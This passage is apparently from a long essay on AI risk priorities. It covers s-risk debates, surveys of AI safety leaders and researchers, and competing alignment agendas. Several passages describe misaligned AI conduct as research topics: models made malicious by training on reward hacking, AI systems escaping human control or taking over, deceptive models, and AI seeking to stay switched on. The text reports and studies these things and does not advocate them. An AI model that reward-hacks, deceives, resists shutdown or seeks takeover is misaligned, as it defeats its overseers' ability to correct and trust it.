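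Brian Tomasik, one of the first people to write about s-risks, argues in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011) that settling space would probably increase total suffering. In *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (2013), he says this gives him mixed feelings about preventing extinction. But he adds that even if he thought preventing extinction was good, he would rather promote better values, because fewer people work on that and values seem easier to change.

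The answer also depends on how much happiness and suffering someone expects in the future. Some prominent effective altruists told the Center on Long-Term Risk that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. If they were right, even the donor with a weight of 100 should want humanity to survive. Althaus and Gloor also expect more happiness than suffering, but think a ratio of a million leaves far too little room for error.

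They also expect most of the happiness to come from a few unlikely futures. In the invented forecast, someone with a weight of 10 would consider nine out of ten futures in which humanity survives worse than extinction, and the tenth, excellent future would exactly offset them.

### Is human survival good on balance?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that human survival is good on balance according to most views that judge actions by their effects on the welfare of conscious beings. They first estimated the value of extending present-day life into space, but the result was inconclusive. It was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight.

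Their main argument is that very few future people will want the exact opposite of what we want. Future people may come to share the values we would hold after careful thought, or they may care about things that seem neutral to us. They are therefore likely to spend far more on creating happiness than on creating misery, and most of the suffering would be a side effect of pursuing other goals.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also offer reasons for pessimists to favour survival:

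- If humans died out, aliens or another species from Earth might settle space and behave worse.
- Humans might find beings who already suffer elsewhere and help them.
- Work against extinction also prevents smaller disasters, whose survivors might rebuild with worse values, and it often makes countries cooperate more.

They conclude that most work against extinction is roughly neutral even for a person who cares mainly about suffering, has unusual values and is sure of them. They make an exception for preventing misaligned AI, which looks good even to that person because such an AI would probably settle space itself.

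People who prioritise reducing suffering give little weight to the popular idea that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to settle space. Descendants kind enough to hold back for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well anyway, and cruel or indifferent ones would not hold back. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* concludes that some money should go towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance.

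DiGiovanni replied that their conclusion was not robust. He objects to their values and also thinks they are too hopeful about the facts. Many longtermists believe that a good future needs several things at once, such as freedom, variety and pleasure, whereas pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. Future people could therefore miss most of what is valuable and still cause a great deal of suffering. Groups that want to spread life will also tend to outgrow those that don't.

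DiGiovanni also questions the argument about aliens. If there is a 20% chance that someone else would settle space after human extinction, they would have to do more than five times as much harm as humans for human survival to result in less harm. In estimating the value of helping beings elsewhere, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed that future people would spend 40 times as much on goals we would share as on opposite ones. DiGiovanni thinks 10 times is the most anyone could justify, and that change alone reverses the result of their estimate.

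If such a guess about the distant future can change the answer, neither side has shown much about whether strongly suffering-focused people should favor survival. The disagreement is smaller for people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally. DiGiovanni accepts that preventing extinction is probably good according to classical utilitarianism, though he doubts that it should be the top priority.

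The kind of disaster also matters. Gloor estimates that around 80–93% of large catastrophes from engineered pathogens or nuclear war would only delay space settlement, because survivors would probably rebuild. Preventing all of them would therefore make settlement only 10–20% more likely. He tentatively thinks this would be slightly bad by downside-focused standards, even allowing for the benefits of a more stable world. He is a little more confident that making rebuilding more likely would be bad if it had no other effect, because a second civilisation might have worse values. The Center on Long-Term Risk has the same worry about disaster shelters, which many longtermists favour, so shelters are one of the clearest points of conflict.

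### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence and deception

Suffering-focused writers firmly reject the idea that someone who thinks survival is harmful has a reason to cause extinction. DiGiovanni argues that violence would disgrace the cause of reducing suffering, so it would be self-defeating even for someone who thought an empty universe was best. An attempt might also cause a disaster short of extinction, which could leave the survivors with more conflict and worse values. And since nobody can be certain of a moral theory, it would be reckless to do something that almost every other theory forbids.

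Some suffering-focused writers say other people's hopes deserve respect. Tomasik recommends making a future in space less likely to contain suffering, without opposing people who dream of going there. The Center on Long-Term Risk advises suffering-focused people to work closely with those who want to prevent extinction.

One argument against deception and secret sabotage is that they destroy trust between people who may disagree only about how the future will go. Suppose two people both think suffering is ten times as important as happiness, but only one is optimistic about the future. If the pessimist secretly obstructed the optimist's work, they could no longer trust each other, even though they share the same values. The pessimist can still argue openly that money spent on preventing extinction would do more good elsewhere.

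### When alignment almost works

According to the near-miss argument, alignment research that falls just short of success could increase suffering. An AI with almost the right goals might create vast numbers of conscious minds for their own sake and get something important wrong, whereas an AI whose goals have nothing to do with people would create such minds only when they were useful to it. This casts doubt on whether both sides should support alignment research, even though a misaligned AI could kill everyone and then fill space with suffering minds.

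An AI's designers might tell it to create as many happy minds as possible without understanding happiness well enough to define it. They might also fail to make it care about simple digital minds that they would have cared about themselves after more thought. If they gave it the values of people who believe that sinners deserve hell, it might build a hell. Even if the designers succeeded completely, there would be some danger, because rivals could threaten to harm people in order to pressure an AI that cares about them.

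Rare near misses could outweigh many successes. To use invented numbers, suppose that a typical misaligned AI causes 10 units of suffering, a well-aligned one causes 1, and a disastrous near miss causes 1,000. Alignment research then prevents 9 units each time it turns a misaligned AI into a well-aligned one, but adds 990 each time it turns one into a disastrous near miss. The research would therefore increase expected suffering if more than one in 111 of the systems it changed became disastrous near misses.

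Nobody knows whether the real proportion would be higher or lower. Gloor thinks that the vast majority of near misses would involve no more suffering than ordinary misalignment, but that a few could be exceptionally bad.

Critics of the argument add that few alignment researchers are trying to give AI a complete set of human values. Much of the field has narrower aims, such as building corrigible systems, which people can correct or switch off. That would give people more time to notice a mistake. People who take near misses seriously reply that these methods may be a step towards the more ambitious ones, and could also leave humans alive in a world where hostile AI systems can threaten them.

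Gloor thinks alignment research is roughly neutral or slightly good for downside-focused people if researchers ignore the worst failures, and very good if they guard against them. He advises against trying to specify human values fully in early AI systems, as does Yudkowsky, who is not a downside-focused thinker. On this view, near misses are a reason to choose alignment methods carefully rather than to oppose the field.

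### A few terrible scenarios or many?

People who prioritize reducing suffering also disagree about how narrowly to focus their efforts. A small number of wars account for most deaths in war, and some infer that they should likewise concentrate on a few rare, disastrous scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's 2020 post *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* gives reasons to doubt this inference, even if future suffering is similarly heavy-tailed.

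Even if a small share of causes produced most suffering, that share could include many different causes, so trying to prevent them would not necessarily mean having a narrow focus. In the United States in 2019, the top 1% of earners received about 6% of all income, and it took the top 20% to reach half. Word use is far more concentrated. In one large collection of American English, 0.27% of the distinct words made up half the text, but that was still 135 words.

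The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that some actions, such as persuading more people to care about the problem, could help against many causes at once. Nobody knows which scenarios are the worst, so anyone who focuses on a single one will probably choose the wrong one. A narrow focus could still make sense if one scenario held most of the expected suffering and people knew how to prevent it, because a broad programme would then waste much of its money.

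### What the two centres work on now

The Center on Long-Term Risk has chosen to focus fairly narrowly on conflict and malice in advanced AI. According to its *Research* page, two agendas cover most of its current work, and its 2020 list of priorities is out of date.

One agenda concerns the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its part in research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to act maliciously more generally. The centre found that training on examples of reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, can cause this. It also led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which trainers ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it at other times. In unpublished work, it studied whether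 training on zero-sum games makes a model spiteful. The centre continued its research on personas in the first half of 2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026).

The other agenda is about bargaining between AI systems. Two systems might each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before learning of the other's commitment, and end up in a fight neither wanted. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, looks for ways to change how they bargain so that every party is better off, whatever strategy each started with. For example, they might agree beforehand to replace a war with a less destructive contest that each side would be equally likely to win. Neither would gain bargaining power, and they would not have to agree on what is fair. But an AI, or the people overseeing it, might make a commitment that rules out such a deal, so the centre is drafting proposals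 for AI companies. It has also published tests for behaviour and reasoning that would hinder such deals, and it studies how its own plans could backfire.

The Center for Reducing Suffering has a wider remit. *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes its research on the worst forms of suffering among all conscious beings, now and in the distant future. The Center publishes free books and essays on suffering-focused ethics and s-risks. According to the post, it also runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks and planned to expand its research and outreach in 2026.

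The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering are both small. For 2026, they hoped to raise $400,000 and $200,000 respectively, which together is less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving granted to Redwood Research in 2025. A donor who cares only moderately more about suffering than about happiness might give to one of them because the work is neglected. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Coefficient Giving among its funders, so at least one large donor already supports work on both reducing suffering and preventing extinction.

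### How much work can both sides support?

Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, lists work that he thinks almost everyone concerned with the distant future can support. He wants people to extend moral concern to animals, future people and perhaps artificial minds. He also wants to avoid war between great powers, which could lead to extinction or extreme cruelty, and to find compromises that give each side most of what it wants. Cultured meat, for example, would let people keep eating meat without making animals suffer. He also suggests caution with powerful technologies, including AI, and better politics, which would help prevent malevolent leadership and permanent dictatorship.

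The table applies the arguments above to several kinds of work. The ratings are rough.

| Kind of work | For reducing extreme suffering | For preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing great-power war and AI arms races | Useful | Useful |
| Alignment methods that let people correct mistakes | Useful | Very useful |
| Keeping malevolent leaders out of power | Very useful | Some use |
| Bargaining methods for AI systems | Very useful | Some use |
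| Moral concern for digital minds | Useful | Little use |
| Vaccines and early detection of new pathogens | Unclear | Very useful |
| Refuges for survivors of a disaster | Possibly harmful | Useful |

The overlap covers much more of what suffering-focused people want than of what people focused on extinction want. This follows from Baumann's definition of the common ground as improving the future on the assumption that civilisation survives. He does not consider work against extinction uncooperative, and notes that preventing nuclear war or pandemics may also make the world more stable. But his list of shared priorities includes little of the work that a donor focused on pandemics would fund, and a good deal of what a donor worried mainly about AI would.

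People can agree that a project is worthwhile and still disagree about whether it should come first. Baumann himself says it is unclear how much progress anyone could make on political reform.

In AI safety, the two goals already overlap in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* say that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI safety researchers, leading AI companies and government AI safety institutes. One alignment researcher has argued that an AI safety field concerned only with s-risks would do much the same work as today's field. Others replied that it would put far more effort into studying conflict between AI systems, as the centre does, and how each alignment method could go terribly wrong.

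Gloor expected the two sides to favour many of the same alignment methods, at least while researchers were not under strong time pressure. Under such pressure, researchers might have to choose between the method most likely to succeed and the one that does the least harm if it fails. If powerful AI arrives within a decade, as many people in the field expect, researchers may face that choice soon.

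## What do surveys show about priorities?

People who explain their priorities at length may not be typical of their field. Surveys reach more people, but most ask how likely a disaster is, and only a few ask what people should work on first.

### What people at a 2026 summit wanted

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the people about to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly.

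Respondents to one question estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

Some of this spread may come from respondents understanding the word "disempowerment" differently. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after careful reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed. Another distinguished losing control to machines with alien values from deliberately handing power to a successor species that kept many human values. A third put the probability of extinction below 10% and that of permanent disempowerment much higher, but thought a disempowered humanity might still have a good future. Someone else wondered how much control most people have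 over their lives even now. Two people who expected AI systems to inherit the world peacefully could therefore give very different answers.

The organisers also asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into several areas. The scale ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover had the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Better futures averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the danger that the field of AI safety developed around, averaged −0.14.

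The last average, −0.14, is close to zero. Across 59 people it adds up to about −8, so it would have been zero if eight people had each answered one step higher on the scale. The total for human takeover was about +46, which is much harder to explain by a few unusual answers.

The average for misaligned AI also combines opposing views from respondents who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) early and those who expected it late. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Those who put the 50% mark at 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI, while those who put it later leaned substantially towards spending less. One possible reason is that people who expect AGI late think researchers will have time to solve alignment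 at the present pace. Respondents with earlier dates also tended to give higher estimates of the overall risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so dates account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

Finally, respondents chose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States received the most votes. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15% of respondents, compared with the about 21% each sub-field would have received if everyone had picked three at random.

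The question was about what to expand, so the 85% may still think technical research is important. The result fits the advice of Dickens and others to give the next donation to advocacy. The options also limited people's answers. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and would have given it "much more".

### Who was invited and what they had read

After the organisers published the results, one reader objected that they had invited people partly because those people already shared a set of ideas. Prominent members of the community had written widely read memos arguing for more work on human takeover, and the organisers had put some of these on the reading list. The reader thought that asking the same people for their priorities and presenting the answers as the view of AI safety leaders would mostly amplify opinions that were already influential. He guessed that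 the group represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

An organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than this. The organisers had recommended some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. The memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its owners were popular. Many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading any memos or seeing the full programme, though the organiser's data on this was incomplete. Disagreements over how the field spent its money had partly prompted the survey, so many people would already have thought about the question.

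Another reader listed groups that care about existential risk but don't belong to the cluster most attendees came from. They included people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supporters of PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of these five groups were decently represented. The reader who listed the groups also doubted that the average view at such a large gathering could reflect the views of the field's leaders, since only a few people in each group do much to shape its thinking.

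The event's purpose partly supports this. According to *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, an announcement of an earlier edition, the organisers wanted a mix of people who could form useful connections, rather than to gather the people doing the most valuable work. People who expect AGI to be far off, or who care mostly about present harms, are also less likely to become AI safety leaders.

The phrase "on the current margin" caused a different problem. Some attendees may have imagined that every budget could grow, and voted for more of nearly everything. Others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more work on human takeover meant spending less on something else. Misaligned AI is an obvious area to cut because it already gets so much money. These attendees could have thought misaligned AI was the greatest danger and still voted to spend less on it.

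The survey is therefore decent evidence that many people in one influential part of the field want more work on the risk of human takeover, but weak evidence about the rest of the field and about whether anyone has become less afraid of misaligned AI.

### A smaller poll and an older survey

MacAskill ran his own poll at the same summit and gave the results in a comment on Hutchinson's essay. He asked people to rank nine areas by where they would allocate one highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Sixteen people replied, and he warned that those who chose to fill in the form were probably not a representative sample.

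AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked first, and misaligned, power-seeking AI ranked second. AI's effects on people's ability to reason and make decisions together tied for third with how to govern the world after AGI. Biological risks ranked fifth, followed in order by the character of AI systems, their welfare and rights, acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other), and the governance of space.

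Misaligned AI was near the top of this list, even though its average in the larger survey was slightly negative. The results are compatible because the larger survey asked whether to change the present share of resources.

MacAskill combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives each area points according to its place on every ballot. With nine areas, a first place could earn 8 points and a last place none. The winner need not be most people's first choice. For example, suppose nine of the sixteen people had ranked misaligned AI first and power concentration second, while the other seven had ranked power concentration first and misaligned AI fourth. Power concentration would have won by 119 points to 107. With so few ballots, one or two more replies could change a close result.

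An older survey shows how varied opinions already were among specialists. In August 2020, three researchers wrote to 135 people at the leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of several ways:

- A single hostile AI quickly became powerful enough to take over the world.
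- Many AI systems learned to seek influence during training and then escaped human control.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, and humanity gradually lost influence over the future.
- AI made a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misused AI.

The median probability for each of these was between 10% and 12.5%, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20%. But individual answers varied widely. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, and nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Most respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

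The median respondent to the 2020 survey assigned a total of 50% to the three scenarios about misaligned AI, leaving the other 50% for everything else. Sixty-nine percent said they had come to think the first scenario less likely since they entered the field. Concern about dangers other than a sudden AI takeover therefore predates the debates of 2025 and 2026. Comparing the two surveys doesn't show that priorities moved from misalignment to dictatorship, because the 2020 respondents estimated how likely scenarios were, while the 2026 respondents said where money should go.

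Small changes in who answers can also change the results a lot. The median respondent to the 2020 survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. Another survey, of 44 people at some of the same organisations, found a median of 30% for a narrower category, catastrophes in which AI systems did not do what their operators intended. Among those who named their employer, about a fifth of the second group worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with one person in 43 in the first. The median at the institute was 70%. The 2020 survey's format may also have made low numbers look more normal, because its list of answers had fourteen options below 10% and two above 90%.

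### What worries AI researchers most

Most AI researchers do not work on safety, and their answers differ greatly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted in June and July 2024, of researchers who had recently published AI papers. The University College London team invited almost 100,000 people chosen at random from a list of authors and analysed 4,260 replies. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

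Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The researchers read 3,718 answers and sorted them into about 50 categories. Only 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk. The table shows the most common worries and those closest to the disasters that concern people in AI safety.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
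| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the low figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for Responsible AI UK by the person who sorted most of the answers, describes them as more varied and more concerned with present-day society than talk of extinction suggests.

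The figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. The team counted an answer about rogue AI and human extinction as existential risk, but put one about high-stakes decisions by AI that might not be aligned with human interests under alignment and control, and one about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" in a third category. Existential risk, alignment, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment add up to 12%. The true share of people with such worries is probably a little lower, because one answer could belong to up to three categories. That is a small minority, but 12% is larger than the share for any single category in the table.

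No single worry dominated. The categories averaged about 2.7% each, and existential risk was slightly above that average, although it ranked only sixteenth. Power concentration was about as common. These researchers' priorities therefore differ from those of the summit's attendees across the full range of worries, not only on extinction.

Beliefs about the future of AI explain some of the variation. Half the respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% said their main worry was existential risk or alignment and 2% said it was hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. But the researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

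Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, runs her own series of surveys of AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about them, she criticises the London team's survey. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own 2023 survey, and says the team does not appear to have tried to measure whether the people who replied were unusual. The London team gives a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, about 7,600 people. Grace's figure counts only the 4,260 replies in the analysis, which are 4.3% of those invited. Both rates are low enough that researchers with strong feelings about AI could have had too much influence on the results, in either direction.

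Age is a further problem. The team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, and researchers' opinions can change quickly when AI improves.

### Agreeing with a concern and putting it first

A much smaller survey seems to contradict the London one. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Two thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. Between 77% and 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

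The 3% and the 78% can both be right because the questions measure different things. Suppose 100 researchers all rate their worry about misuse at 8 out of 10 and their worry about extinction at 7. All of them would agree that researchers should be concerned about extinction, but none would name it as their greatest worry. A person can agree with any number of statements but can name only one greatest worry, so the results of that question leave out all their other worries.

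The two surveys also used different words. A catastrophe need not be existential, so some of those who agreed with Field's statement may have been thinking of a large cyberattack or a pandemic. The statement was also about what technical researchers should be concerned about, and someone could accept that concern as a professional duty even if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

Field's other results make this reading more plausible. In the same sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI were "generally overstated", and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered all three questions, at least 20% of respondents must have said both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. Someone can consistently hold both views, but a person who does would not put preventing catastrophe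 first.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety research may explain much of the scepticism. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Fear of AI could also be what led some of them to read about the idea. During the survey, respondents read one of four short passages on AI, assigned at random, and their opinions barely changed afterwards. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those interested in safety may have been the most willing to take part.

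Polls on the 2023 statement about extinction risk show the same gap between agreeing with a goal and prioritizing it. The statement called for making this risk "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey at Harvard, 70% of American voters agreed with that wording in July 2023, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Because the statement placed the risk alongside others, people could agree without ranking anything. When Coleman and colleagues had Americans rank preventing extinction against other public goals, most of those goals came ahead of it.

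For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about the probability of outcomes like extinction, with wording that varied at random. The median answer was 5% or 10% for every version.

| What people had to do | Who answered | Result |
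|---|---|---|
| Name the one thing that worries them most about AI | AI researchers, 2024 | 3% named existential risk |
| Say whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | AI experts, published 2025 | 77–78% agreed |
| Say whether reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | American voters, 2023 | 70% agreed |
| Estimate the probability of extinction or something similarly bad | AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 5% or 10% |

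Grace's team invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in its survey, but he declined after looking at the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

In reply to objections like his, AI Impacts points out that half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, which limits how much their leaving could have distorted the result. Respondents who had thought little or hardly at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that number did not come from committed safety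 advocates.

The wording of a question about small probabilities can greatly change the answers. In one experiment, people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates of extinction risk almost a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts points out that only one experiment has found this effect, and that even if it is real, the lower estimates may not be better. It also says it is unclear what its own respondents had in mind, since its questions combined extinction with severe and permanent disempowerment.

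If people simply multiplied probability by moral weight, it would be puzzling that the median estimate of extinction risk is 5% but only 3% name extinction as their top worry. Someone who thought extinction was 100 times as bad as widespread misuse would give a 5% chance of extinction a weight of 5 and certain misuse a weight of 1, and should worry more about extinction. Perhaps most researchers give extinction a lower weight than that, care mainly about the next few years, or don't feel much worry about numbers they produced for a questionnaire. Comparing the two surveys can't show which explanation is right, because different people answered them.

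### Newer surveys, newer orders

Several surveys from 2026 ask about other dangers besides extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of comparisons. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then can revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries took part in at least one of three rounds.

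The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would take no new precautions, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

In the scenario without new precautions, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: AI with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. These gaps are tiny, so the order of the five risks means little.

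Everyone on the panel also chose the three risks that concerned them most, and the order changed:

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Relying too much on AI, or using it unsafely, ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth in severity. Such differences may arise partly because experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise but could choose any of the 24 risks as a top concern. They may also care about things the severity scale left out. Even the most popular choice appeared on just over a quarter of the lists, so the panel was far from agreeing on what to put first.

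New precautions lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from every risk. The estimate fell by about 10 percentage points to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and by 8 points to 9% for misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating a large drop as a sign that a risk is tractable. Work on the risk may already have been under way, or a high estimate may have had more room to fall. They did not ask how tractable each risk was or which precautions would work, so their list ranks perceived dangers and does not show where additional funding should go.

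For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This again shows agreement rather than a ranking, because a person can believe that several risks are among the most urgent. The risk also spans the usual categories, since AI that improves itself could take over or give one company enough power to do so. Researchers in universities were more doubtful than those in companies that automating AI research would cause explosive growth.

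People define "AI risk" differently. In its 2026 survey on major risks from AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who attributed a smaller share of catastrophic risk to AI rejected the idea that AI was entangled with everything and treated the main non-AI dangers as large risks in their own right. Someone who thinks AI will play a part in any future war or pandemic could therefore report a much larger AI risk than someone who expects the same events but considers them separate from AI.

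### The reasons behind a vote

None of these surveys can show how much disagreement comes from moral weights and how much from beliefs about facts. Someone could vote for more work on human takeover because of their view of any of the four quantities in the formula for the value of an extra dollar, p × w × t / F. Comments from the summit suggest which ones some respondents had in mind. One respondent thought that every area deserved much more support and so answered mainly according to how neglected each was. Another expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism but feared that the same agencies might help create an authoritarian state. A third thought that politicians and the public would find human takeover easier to understand. These are judgements about funding, probability and tractability. None of the published comments on how to divide resources compares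 how bad a lasting dictatorship would be with how bad extinction would be.

The Delphi study compared different harms by fixing their weights in advance. More than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion and a worldwide collapse of democracy all counted as "catastrophic". A million deaths would be worth $7 trillion, or 70 times the financial threshold, at the $7 million a life that Shulman and Thornley took from American transport policy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The top level also has no upper limit, so experts who care most about extinction could not rate a disaster that killed everybody as worse than one that killed two million people.

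Field's survey did include a question with a moral element, which asked whether some AI systems, now or in the future, might have a welfare of their own that people should care about. 57% agreed. Field reports that the answers had little correlation with people's other opinions about AI, but AI safety researchers agreed much more strongly, averaging 4.29 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. The question also combines a factual matter with a moral one, so someone who disagreed might doubt that machines can be conscious or have interests, or might not care if they do.

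A survey of people who work in national security comes closer to measuring belief about the risk and tolerance for it separately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) covers policymakers, military planners and technical experts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, supported it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% of respondents thought the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI.

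Comparing each person's risk estimate with their own limit shows more than the estimate alone. Suppose someone values American leadership at b and gives a catastrophe a moral weight of w. If they consider only these two things, the highest risk they should accept for leadership is b / w. Two officials who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% might set limits of 5% and 20%. The one with the lower limit may consider a catastrophe four times as bad, or may expect a quarter as much good from staying ahead of China.

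## Why do people who fear the same outcome back different research agendas?

People who give AI takeover the same moral weight can still set different priorities because they disagree about how much each kind of work would reduce its probability. Among those who consider takeover the worst danger, some study the inner workings of neural networks, some develop mathematical theories of agency, some draft laws, and some campaign to stop the development of advanced AI.

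Much of the disagreement is about facts. People differ on how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard alignment is, whether AI systems can do the alignment research themselves, and whether governments can act.

| Belief | Work it favours |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI will arrive soon and will resemble today's language models | Testing current models and studying how they work inside |
| Alignment needs ideas that nobody has had yet, and there is time to find them | Theoretical research |
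| AI systems will soon be good at alignment research, and people will be able to check their work | Building automated researchers and giving them the problem |
| Governments can set rules that companies will follow | Laws, standards and treaties |
| Alignment will take far longer than companies will wait, and governments can make them wait | A halt |

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, records how 17 specialists reason about these questions. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, so the interviews include criticism of its theoretical work but little defence of it.

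### Tests now or understanding later

Six interviewees favoured mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing by reverse-engineering it. Four favoured black-box evaluations, which test how a model behaves without looking inside it. Both kinds of work could reveal that a model is dangerous before anyone relies on it.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thought interpretability was essential because he most wanted to detect deception and doubted that any other method could rule it out. Ajeya Cotra thought evaluations could provide up to 85% of what the field needed. She thought interpretability might provide all of it after some breakthroughs, but that there might not be time for them. Taken literally, her numbers imply that someone who could choose only one should choose interpretability if the chance of a timely breakthrough was above 85%. Someone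 who expects powerful AI in 2045 might think the chance is that high, while someone who expects it in 2028 probably would not. But Hubinger's argument does not depend on when powerful AI arrives. If one undetected deceptive system could take over the world, getting 85% of what the field needs may be much less useful than it sounds.

Work on current models is also more useful if future ones resemble them. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a larger and improved language model, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the four, recalled that many people once expected general intelligence to look like AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, because it was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. Two of the seven would study language models even if those models were unlikely to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can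 experiment on a kind of system that does not exist yet.

### Theory and experiment

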